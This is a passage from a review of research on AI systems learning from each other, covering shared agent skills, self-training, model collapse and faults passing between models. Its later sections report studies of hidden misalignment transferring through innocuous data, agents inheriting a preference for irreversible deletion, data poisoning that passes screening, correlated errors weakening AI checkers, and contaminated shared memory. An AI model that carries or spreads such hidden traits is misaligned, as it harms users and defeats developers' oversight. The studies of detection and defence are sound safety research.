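One agent found a security flaw in a shared skill file (written instructions that other agents can install) and published a warning. Within 24 hours, another agent had built and shared a tool to check for the flaw, and others suggested improvements. Agents also posted procedures for testing code and for turning emails into podcasts. Many organised their memories the same way, with one file of long-term lessons, daily logs and separate skill files.

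This shows that agents can circulate advice without researchers organising it, but it is very weak evidence that they learn from it. Nobody measured whether an agent did its work better after reading a post. One person coded the observations, and the researchers ran their own agents on the platforms. People could post while pretending to be agents, and many registered accounts were probably inactive. OpenClaw, the software that many of these agents run on, comes with the memory arrangement they share, which explains the similarity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present their observations as a source of research questions. A basic test would be to give agents the same tasks before and after they install a shared skill.

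### Text or weights?

Passing on a lesson as text is faster than updating a model's weights. The next agent can use the text as soon as the model has written it. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* argues that updating the weights after every experience would take too much time and computation. Text in the prompt can also be easier to apply in new ways. A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may fail when asked who Aristotle's teacher was, but it can easily answer if the sentence is in its prompt.

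Passing on a lesson as text doesn't always take less computation than training it into the model's weights, because the model has to process the text each time it uses the lesson. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it, so using a lesson three times takes about as much as one training pass over it. One pass is rarely enough to teach something reliably, and software can reuse some of the computation for parts of a prompt that don't change. Still, a lesson that a company's agents need thousands of times a day may be worth training into the weights. Maintaining a library also takes computation. EvoLib used 13% to 46% of its language model calls, depending on the benchmark, to grade attempts and to extract and merge lessons. Yao and colleagues report that agents with their library used 5.5% fewer tokens on tasks, but that figure leaves out the tokens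 used to build the library.

People can read, correct or delete a written lesson, which is much harder to do with a change spread over billions of weights. Reading a lesson doesn't show whether it helps, so both XferAgent and EvoLib track results.

Text's clearest advantage is that it can pass between models with different internal structures, including models whose weights only their owners can change. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, a library written by the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on new tasks from 56.5 to 69.4. Using Gemini's unmerged summaries instead lowered the score to 43.9, probably because they included more of Gemini's mistakes. Averaging weight changes would not have worked because the two models are so different.

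Changes to a model's weights can store much more experience than text in a prompt. A prompt has limited space, and adding lessons makes it harder for the model to find the relevant ones. Yao and colleagues found that most agents used only about two insights per task, and that a library of around 20 worked almost as well as one of 200. A small library can therefore be enough for general advice, but a training run can store millions of small patterns that nobody would write down.

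Writing a lesson also discards whatever seems unimportant at the time. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* compares this with an experiment in which rats explored a maze without looking for food and later, when hungry, remembered where the food was. An agent that saves only what helped with its current task would have lost that information. The paper therefore recommends keeping full records and extracting lessons from them when a new task arrives.

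So far, adding full records directly to the prompt has often worked badly. In Xu and colleagues' planning tasks, it lowered the success rate from 62.8% to 39.4%. The proposal might still work, since a model would first select the relevant information from the records, but searching them for every task would take more time and storage.

Some skills are also hard to put into words, such as which motor commands give a robot a gentle grip.

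## When can a system surpass the AI systems it learned from?

An AI system that learns from another system's weights, outputs or written lessons isn't necessarily limited to what that system had learned. If it were, a group of AI systems could spread what its best members had learned but could never get beyond it.

### What the information limit rules out

The exact form of the objection is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be what the student is supposed to learn about, such as the right answers to a set of problems. Let D be the teacher's outputs and Z the student's weights after training. If the student learns about X only through D, then

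I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a problem has 16 equally likely answers and the teacher's output narrows them down to 4, that output carries log₂(16/4) = 2 bits of information about the answer. On average, no amount of training on that output will let the student narrow the answers further. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that randomness can change what a model tries during training but adds no information about X unless it is correlated with X.

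The theorem applies only if the student has no other source of information about X, and most useful training loops provide one. A proof checker shows which of the teacher's proofs are valid, which is information the proofs don't contain. Contact with the world also provides information, as it did for Levine and colleagues' grasping arms.

Several teachers can also provide more information than any one of them. If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of the time. But models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes, and if all three always failed on the same questions, the vote would be right only 70% of the time.

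The inequality also ignores how much computation it takes to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. But real readers have limited computing power, so they can't use that information until the message is decrypted.

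Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply the same idea to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games without any human games to imitate. The rules of chess fit on a page and already determine the best move in every position. In the standard theory, AlphaZero's weights therefore contain almost no information that wasn't in the rules and the training program, yet the system plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and by this measure computation can create information. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement, accepts that more computation can make more of the existing information accessible. But computation can't reveal facts that the inputs don't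 determine, such as how slippery a particular cup is.

### Selecting the right answers

Suppose a teacher has a 30% chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. With a perfect verifier, a developer could keep only the right answers and train a student on them. The student might then get far more than 30% right on its first attempt, even though the teacher wrote every answer it learned from.

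Real verifiers make mistakes. If the teacher is right with probability b, and the verifier passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are right = b / (b + (1 − b) · f)

If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 0.05), then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.035) = 90% of the answers it accepts are right. On harder problems, which the teacher gets right only 2% of the time, that share falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.049) = 29%. To bring it back to 90%, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 440. Verifiers therefore have to be much more accurate on problems a model rarely solves, which are the ones it would gain most from learning.

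The first round raises the student from 2% right to 29%. Whether repeating the process helps further depends on why the wrong answers passed. If the verifier's mistakes are random, 89% of the answers it accepts in the second round are right. But suppose the verifier always passes the same kind of wrong answer, such as programs that run but do the wrong thing. After one round, the student writes only right answers and wrong answers of that kind. All of them pass, so the filter removes nothing and the student stays at 29%.

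Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) prove in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* that if a model reviewing its own work gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, training on the answers it accepts is the same as training without a filter. They also tested this with four code-writing models over five rounds. In each round, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Every model ended below its starting score with every filter. Qwen2.5-Coder began by solving 37.2% of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. It ended at 4.3% with no filter, 9.8% when programs had to compile, and 12.2% when the model chose the programs it rated best.

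Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires verification from outside the model. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because self-review did better on HumanEval+ than either outside filter for three of the four models. The outside filters were also weak, since they checked whether a program compiled, or whether it was too short or repetitive, but not whether it did its task. In the last round, 90% of the programs accepted by the compile filter ran successfully, compared with 33% without a filter, but the model still got worse. Running each program on test cases would have been a fairer trial of outside verification.

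*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of model-made data was far better for training than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data. But a filter that is too narrow can remove variety that later rounds need. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that this happens when an organisation selects model-made data by comparing it with its own small dataset.

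### Self-training and self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, combined selection with search. Before each move, it explored many continuations and usually found a better move than its network would have chosen without search. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the moves the search selected and to predict who would win. The improved network made the next search better. The rules of the game determined the winner, so the verifier was never wrong.

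In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, which applied selection to language models. The model wrote out its reasoning for each problem. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process.

A common explanation of such gains is sharpening. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), self-training mostly makes a model more likely to produce good answers that it could already produce occasionally. A model that used to need eight attempts may then need one. This makes the model more reliable, but the improvement stops once it reliably solves everything it could sometimes solve before. Sharpening can also have drawbacks. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models got better on their first attempts while their answers became less varied and they did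 worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

The starting accuracy matters even more when nobody supplies the right answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on logic puzzles without using the correct solutions. The accuracy of the 1-billion-weight model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while that of the 4-billion-weight model rose by a relative 31.2%. The researchers estimate that a model had to start at about 30% accuracy before checking its own answers did more good than harm. The threshold presumably differs between tasks, but this estimate fits the calculation above, in which an imperfect verifier works well at 30% and badly at 2%.

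Another substitute for right answers is a majority vote among a model's own attempts. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 25% of the time, training on the vote makes the right answer more likely. If the percentages are reversed, training makes the wrong answer more likely. The survey reports that rewards from majority votes improved models at first, but that long training ended in sudden collapse because the models learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones.

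In newer systems, the model also writes the problems. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, train one role to set problems that are hard but solvable and another to solve them. Nothing in this design sets an obvious upper limit, but in practice progress tends to stop. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, investigated why, using mathematical theorems written in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. Three copies of a model with 7 billion weights played the roles of solver, problem-setter and guide. Each round had four steps:

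1. For every target theorem that the solver hadn't yet proved, the problem-setter wrote a related but easier theorem.
2. The solver made eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checked the proofs.
3. The solver trained on its correct proofs of theorems that it had proved in no more than half of its attempts.
4. The problem-setter earned a reward of (1 − s) × g for each new theorem, where s was the share of successful attempts and g was the guide's rating of how relevant and clearly stated the theorem was. It earned nothing if every attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30%.

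The researchers ran this on 3,323 target theorems. Ordinary reinforcement learning never proved 1,346 of them in 4 million attempts. The self-play system proved almost 10% of those in 8 million attempts, and a curve fitted to its results levelled off 7% higher than the curve for ordinary reinforcement learning. After about 200 rounds, it had proved more of the targets than a version of the model with 671 billion weights, but it had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, while the larger model had only four attempts at each. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence that the invented theorems helped.

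Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out what keeps self-play working. Without the guide, more than 80% of the invented theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. These theorems were awkward enough to earn the problem-setter its reward, but training on them did little to help the solver prove the targets. Even so, the estimated limit fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%, not much more than the uncertainty in the fitted curves. Inventing theorems without reference to the unproved targets was much worse, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers stopped training the problem-setter, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it was given and ran out of useful practice.

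Progress could also stop when a common training method made the solver's answers nearly identical from one attempt to the next. The solver then either always proved a theorem or never did. If a solver succeeds on half of its attempts, a group of eight will almost certainly contain both successes and failures. If it succeeds on 1% or 99% of them, only about 8% of groups will contain both, and the rest give no information about which attempts were better.

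Other recent loops have levelled off much sooner. *StudyBench* (2026) ran five self-improvement methods on Qwen3-8B for between 8 and 614 GPU hours, and in every case performance later in the run either fluctuated around a plateau or declined. The method with the highest plateau, 44.3%, was not the one that used the most compute. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), gains stopped after the third of six rounds. The paper's explanation is that this type of self-play trains a model to make its answers indistinguishable from human examples, so there is nothing left to learn once they match. *Tool-R0* (2026) trained models to use software tools. The smaller models levelled off within five rounds, while one with 3 billion weights was still improving. Five rounds is too few to tell whether the larger model had a higher limit or was just slower to reach it.

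### Learning from a weaker teacher

A student can surpass its teacher without a verifier if it already has abilities that the teacher lacks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much more capable model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the result with the capable model's performance when trained on correct labels:

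share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and that model. GPT-4 typically recovered half of the gap on language tasks when supervised by a teacher about as capable as GPT-2. Adding a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, and none of its variations worked well on every task.

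GPT-4's extra ability came from its earlier training on text. The labels mostly indicated which of its existing abilities to use. Whether the student learns the teacher's mistakes depends on whether those mistakes form a pattern. Suppose a teacher mislabels 30% of film reviews at random. A student that can't memorise each review will do best by predicting the most common label for each kind of review, which is the correct one. If the teacher instead labels every sarcastic review as positive, the student can learn that simple rule.

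*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) turns this into a prediction, that the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals how much it still disagrees with its teacher after training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the underlying result as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε)

where ε is a remainder that has to be small for the result to be useful. The paper also notes that such proofs often assume that the student is able to represent the correct answer. Without some assumption of this kind, disagreement could just as easily mean that the student had found new ways to be wrong.

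A student can sometimes surpass its teacher without being the more capable model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studied a teacher and student that were the same kind of simple linear model. The student had too few labelled examples to reproduce its teacher exactly, so it could avoid copying some of the teacher's errors. Lu and Liu's finding that a slightly weaker teacher can help a language model has an additional explanation, because their students also learned from real text.

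Consistent errors are harder to overcome. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that if the student's earlier knowledge and the teacher's labels are both biased, mixing the two generally doesn't give the right answer, even with unlimited data. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students of weak teachers still tend to do worse than models trained on correct labels. It also warns that when the new data differ from what the teacher was trained on, confident mistakes can ruin the student's training.

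### Learning across generations

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether simulated agents could build on what earlier generations worked out, as people do, by copying some of it and changing the rest. Each new agent started with random weights and practised in an environment where it could watch the best agent of the previous generation. The chance of seeing the older agent fell steadily from 100% to zero during training. The new agent earned rewards only for its own performance, so it had a reason to copy its predecessor only where that helped.

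In one task, agents predicted a fixed sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each mistake. After a single handover, the new agents did better than an agent that had trained continuously for as long as five generations. In another task, agents looked for a short route between cities whose positions they couldn't all see. By the second generation, they beat the agent that had trained continuously for longer, but later generations improved little.

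Part of this advantage came from starting again. An agent that trains for a long time can get stuck in habits it formed early, and resetting the last two layers of its network also improved its score. Agents that combined resetting with learning from a predecessor did best, so both seem to have helped.

In a second version of the experiment, the agents' weights stayed fixed and each generation learned only by updating its memory. Before that, the agents had practised with a demonstrator that could see the answers but sometimes made mistakes. In the digit task, agents whose demonstrator had been too accurate improved less over the generations, apparently because they had learned to copy instead of exploring. Too unreliable a demonstrator was also bad, because the agents had little reason to watch it.

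These results show how a student can use its teacher as a starting point without being limited by it, because the rewards provide information about where the teacher is wrong. But the tasks were small, including one on a 7-by-7 grid, and the software chose the best agent of each generation to be the next demonstrator, so the results don't show that generations of large models would keep improving.

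### Model collapse

If models learn repeatedly from one another's outputs with no verifier and no new data, each round can lose information that later rounds cannot recover. The simplest example is to draw 100 samples from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, and keep repeating the process, each time sampling only from the newest curve.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean lies in the middle of whichever samples were drawn, so they are slightly closer to it, on average, than to the true mean. As Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, the expected estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true variance for n samples. With 100 samples, the expected variance after t rounds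 is therefore

E[σₜ²] = 0.99ᵗ · σ₀²

It falls by 1% a round, to 37% of the original after 100 rounds. With 10,000 samples per round, it would still be at 99%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, but the variance still eventually shrinks to zero, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. This happens because random changes multiply. If a number rises by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next, it ends at 75% of where it started, although the two changes average zero. With 100 samples and the unbiased estimate, a typical chain of models would have only about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds. The average over many chains would stay at 100%, because a few would end up with far too much variance. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the number of samples must grow faster than linearly from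 round to round to keep the variance from shrinking to zero.

When models learn from other models' outputs, rare facts tend to be lost first. If one text in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 texts won't mention it. A model trained only on a sample without the fact can't learn it, and neither can a model trained only on that model's outputs.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some strange text that it would never have generated. They also became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, though the decline was minor when the researchers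 kept 10% of the original data in every round. The researchers generated the text with a method that searches for the most probable continuation, which probably reduced variety faster than random sampling would have.

### Does keeping real data prevent collapse?

Real training sets usually grow over time, while Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment discarded the old data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two approaches using language models with 9 to 125 million weights and a collection of simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, the loss on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When they added the new stories to everything collected so far, the loss stayed level or fell. Replacing the data with an equally large set of purely model-made stories still made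 the models worse, so the size of the dataset wasn't the whole explanation. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so what mattered was keeping a fixed original, not that people had written it.)

They also worked out why this happens in a simple linear model. When new data replace the old, every round adds about the same amount of squared error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the dataset, and it adds squared error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the error stays bounded.

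A bounded error only means the models don't get much worse, and it isn't always guaranteed. In the same study, image generators trained on accumulated data still declined slowly, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the proofs depend on further mathematical conditions.

For the error to keep shrinking, new real data have to arrive. Turgeman and Tirer studied a bell curve fitted to a growing pool of real and model-made samples, with no way to tell them apart. They proved that if any fixed share of each new batch is real, however small, the fitted curve eventually converges to the true one. It can take an extremely long time, however. If the model-made share α is above one half, the squared error of the estimated mean shrinks in proportion to

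N^(−2(1 − α))

where N is the total number of samples. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is model-made, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. If less than half is model-made, the error shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data. Being able to identify the real samples would therefore be most valuable when they are a small minority but still arriving in useful numbers.

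Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on small photographs. It stayed better than its starting point when every batch included some real photos, and it never improved when there were none. But when most of the new images were model-made, it stopped improving after a while, which their theory doesn't predict.

Losing variety isn't always harmful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* found that when generations of simple networks learn from one another's outputs, their language can become regular and structured rather than degrade, because regular patterns are easier to learn and pass on. This helps if the lost irregularities were noise, but not if they were rare facts the model needed.

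### When a loop gains, stalls or decays

Suppose a model trains on a selection of its own outputs, and the selection keeps a right answer with probability r and a wrong one with probability f. The kept answers are more accurate than the model's usual ones whenever r is greater than f, so even a poor verifier can produce a gain in the first round. The gains continue only if r stays above f for the new kinds of answer the model learns to write, and if there are problems it solves sometimes but not always. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, Lean met the first condition and the invented theorems helped meet the second.

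A loop stalls when r equals f on everything the model now writes, or when the model either always or never solves the remaining problems. At that point, more computation of the same kind won't help much. The loop needs a better verifier, new problems at the right difficulty, or information from outside, such as from experiments or a teacher that makes different mistakes.

A model trained repeatedly on its own outputs gets worse when the selection method favours wrong answers, as a majority vote does when the most common answer is wrong. It can also get worse without this bias if each round replaces the training data with a limited sample of the model's outputs. Keeping the original data slows or stops this second kind of decline, but it doesn't correct a verifier that rewards mistakes.

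Developers can easily miss decay if they measure progress with the same verifier that selects the training data. When Song and colleagues' models scored their own code, the scores rose while the share of programming problems the models solved fell. Developers need tests that play no part in the training to detect this.

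## What faults pass from one AI system to another?

A student model can pick up its teacher's mistakes and bad habits along with its skills. Developers usually try to prevent this by filtering the teacher's answers, for example to remove wrong solutions and offensive text. Filtering can't catch everything, because some traits pass from teacher to student through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

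### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, through instructions or extra training. This model, the teacher, then wrote lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that broke a strict format, which left no words in the data. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, and its preference for owls rose substantially. With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

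Harmful traits passed on in the same way. When the teacher was misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways its developers wouldn't want, its student gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations such as 666. In an example from Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a user complained about their husband and the student recommended killing him. The effect also occurred with computer code and worked solutions to maths problems. Language models couldn't reliably detect the hidden traits in the data, and the researchers found no sign of them after reading many examples.

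Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Suppose one of a model's outputs is 2w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are weights, and training the teacher to favour owls raised its w₁ by 0.1. The teacher's output is now 0.2 higher than the student's. Training the student to match it by gradient descent raises the student's w₁ and w₂ in the ratio 2 to 1, even though the training example had nothing to do with owls. If w₁ also affects answers about animals, the student's answers now favour owls slightly more.

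In general, let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of how quickly each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, so with a squared-error loss, a step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. Then

(student's change) · Δ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher. If the two models start with different weights, their outputs differ for many reasons besides the owl training, and the argument fails. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also points out that the theorem guarantees only the first step. The theorem shows why transfer is possible, but not how strong it will be after thousands of steps.

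The experiments mostly fit the theorem. A GPT-4.1 nano student picked up a trait from numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, but a student based on Qwen2.5 did not. Traits also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think began from the same partly trained model.

### What does the student learn?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transfer more specifically to a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its representations. The researchers obtained the vector by measuring the average change that an instruction to love an animal made to the teacher's representations. When they added this vector to a model without the instruction, the model produced number lists that passed on the preference. Removing the vector while keeping the instruction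 prevented nearly all of the transfer. The students learned a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the new behaviour.

A vector for cats makes a model more likely to write about cats and, because of that model's particular weights, slightly more likely to produce certain numbers. A student model with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it more likely to write about cats. In a different model, the same numbers have no particular connection with cats.

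Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a common method that trains a small set of add-on weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, and in 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. The effect also depended on the size of the add-on, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

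Calling the effect an "artifact" now looks too strong. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites later work in which it appeared with add-ons of every size, once the step size and amount of data suited each one. Tang, Anand and Paulo also produced it by training all the weights of a small model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). The effect still seems to depend on the prompt, so a safety test with the wrong prompt could miss a trait.

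### Which models are at risk?

Tang and colleagues also found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary for a preference to pass from teacher to student. They trained students with 160 million weights on number lists and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training text in a different order, 19% did, and the median increase was under 1 point.

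Other researchers found similarly weak transfer between different models. In Liu, Dong and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), 45.2% of a Qwen student's answers were misaligned after it trained on numbers from a misaligned Qwen teacher. When the teacher and student were different models, the average stayed below 1% in all six pairings.

But using a different model as the student is not a reliable safeguard. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a Qwen teacher to identify itself as GPT. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of the teacher's number lists ranked GPT first among its possible identities. More data also strengthened transfer when the teacher and student were the same model. With an "evil" teacher, AI judges rated 10.7% of the student's answers unsafe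 after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A trial on a small sample could therefore miss a trait that appears after full training.

On-policy distillation may be riskier, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token. When Tang and colleagues used this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The training text never mentioned bears, but the teacher put bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer, so this kind of transfer is easier to understand, and probably easier to block, than transfer through numbers.

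In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more dangerous trait, a preference for deleting things. They trained a teacher agent to have this preference, had it plan safe tasks such as listing files, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. A student trained on the remaining plans irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its episodes in a simulated system, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs, and the researchers couldn't determine what in the plans carried it.

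### Finding and removing a hidden trait

If developers know which trait to look for, they can limit it during training. Liu and colleagues tracked how far a student model had moved in the direction of misalignment and penalised movement outside a narrow range. This reduced a Qwen student's misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with no loss of accuracy on the number task.

Unknown traits are harder to deal with. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have one teacher generate data for several unrelated tasks and train a separate copy of a model on each dataset. A skill such as arithmetic should change the weights a lot for some tasks and little for others, while a hidden trait should change them by about the same amount every time. When the trait and the skills vary independently across tasks, the method in effect gives each a score of

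average change / variance of the change across tasks

Suppose a skill has an average change of 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and a trait has an average change of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The skill scores 5/9, or 0.56. The trait scores 1/0.01, or 100, even though it changes the weights much less.

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the direction found in this way removed animal preferences with almost no effect on task performance. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could identify the trait. The tests covered one model and simple preferences, and the method could miss a trait that appears only in certain situations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes another method, which recovers a readable instruction that reflects the trait hidden in a dataset.

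People can also put harmful data into a training set on purpose. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that harmful training data can pass safety screening. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that, in small models, adding clean data doesn't always dilute the harm. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed Cloud and colleagues' study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. Provenance records, which show which model produced each dataset and under what instructions, would help with both accidents and misuse by giving developers a reason to test a student for its teacher's known faults even when the data look clean.

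### Shared mistakes

Developers often use one model to check another's work. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong. If the checker misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all answers are wrong and undetected. If the checker shares the model's misconceptions and misses 70% of the errors, that figure rises to 7%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

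Shared errors also weaken majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Part of that 6.2-point gap may reflect weaker models outvoting the best one.

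*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the problem for rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, averaging n estimates is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation between models was 0.591, so 30 estimates were worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or 1.65 independent ones. Even a million would be worth less than 1.7.

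It is less clear how much of this comes from models learning from one another. Shared training text and teachers would produce shared errors, but so would misleading questions. In the estimation study, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, which doesn't fit the 2025 finding about developers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A few faulty answer keys could explain some of that excess.

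Choosing more varied models seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), more diverse groups of models gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable but less diverse groups, but the difference could be due to chance. A proof checker or a physical measurement is probably a better check than a second language model, because its errors don't come from the same training text.

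### False lessons in shared memory

Agents that share written lessons can spread a mistake even when no model is being trained. If one agent misreads a document and saves a false fact, other agents may retrieve it and repeat it in their own notes. In an example from *ConsistencyGate* (2026), an agent saves 2015 as the year Alice graduated, although the source gives 2012. Checks for relevance or novelty can't catch this error, since the wrong year is as relevant as the right one. An agent can catch it by comparing each entry with its source before saving it. In tests where half of the candidate entries were false, agents that saved everything scored 0.23 to 0.47 out of 1 on questions about the stored material.

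Filters cannot recognise some harmful memory entries. In 200 runs for *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), a classifier rated every summary of a toxic conversation as clean. Agents that used these summaries still wrote substantially more toxic responses than agents with summaries of neutral conversations. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that deliberate tampering can spread through messages and shared files as well as memory.

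Tracking results, as XferAgent and EvoLib do, can identify lessons that often fail. It is much worse at catching lessons that rarely fail but do serious harm when they do. XferAgent's formula gives a score of 98/102, or 0.96, to a lesson that was in the prompt for 100 tasks, 97 of which succeeded, even if the other three ended with the loss of a customer's records. To catch such lessons, developers would need to record the severity of failures as well as their number.

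Removing a bad lesson is also difficult. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls this an open problem, because a deletion has to reach every copy that agents have derived from the original. Merging similar lessons improves a library in other ways but makes removal harder. If software has combined one false lesson with five true ones, deleting the false lesson leaves its content in the merged version. Provenance records would let developers find the merged lesson and rebuild it from the other five.

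### Do corrections spread as easily?

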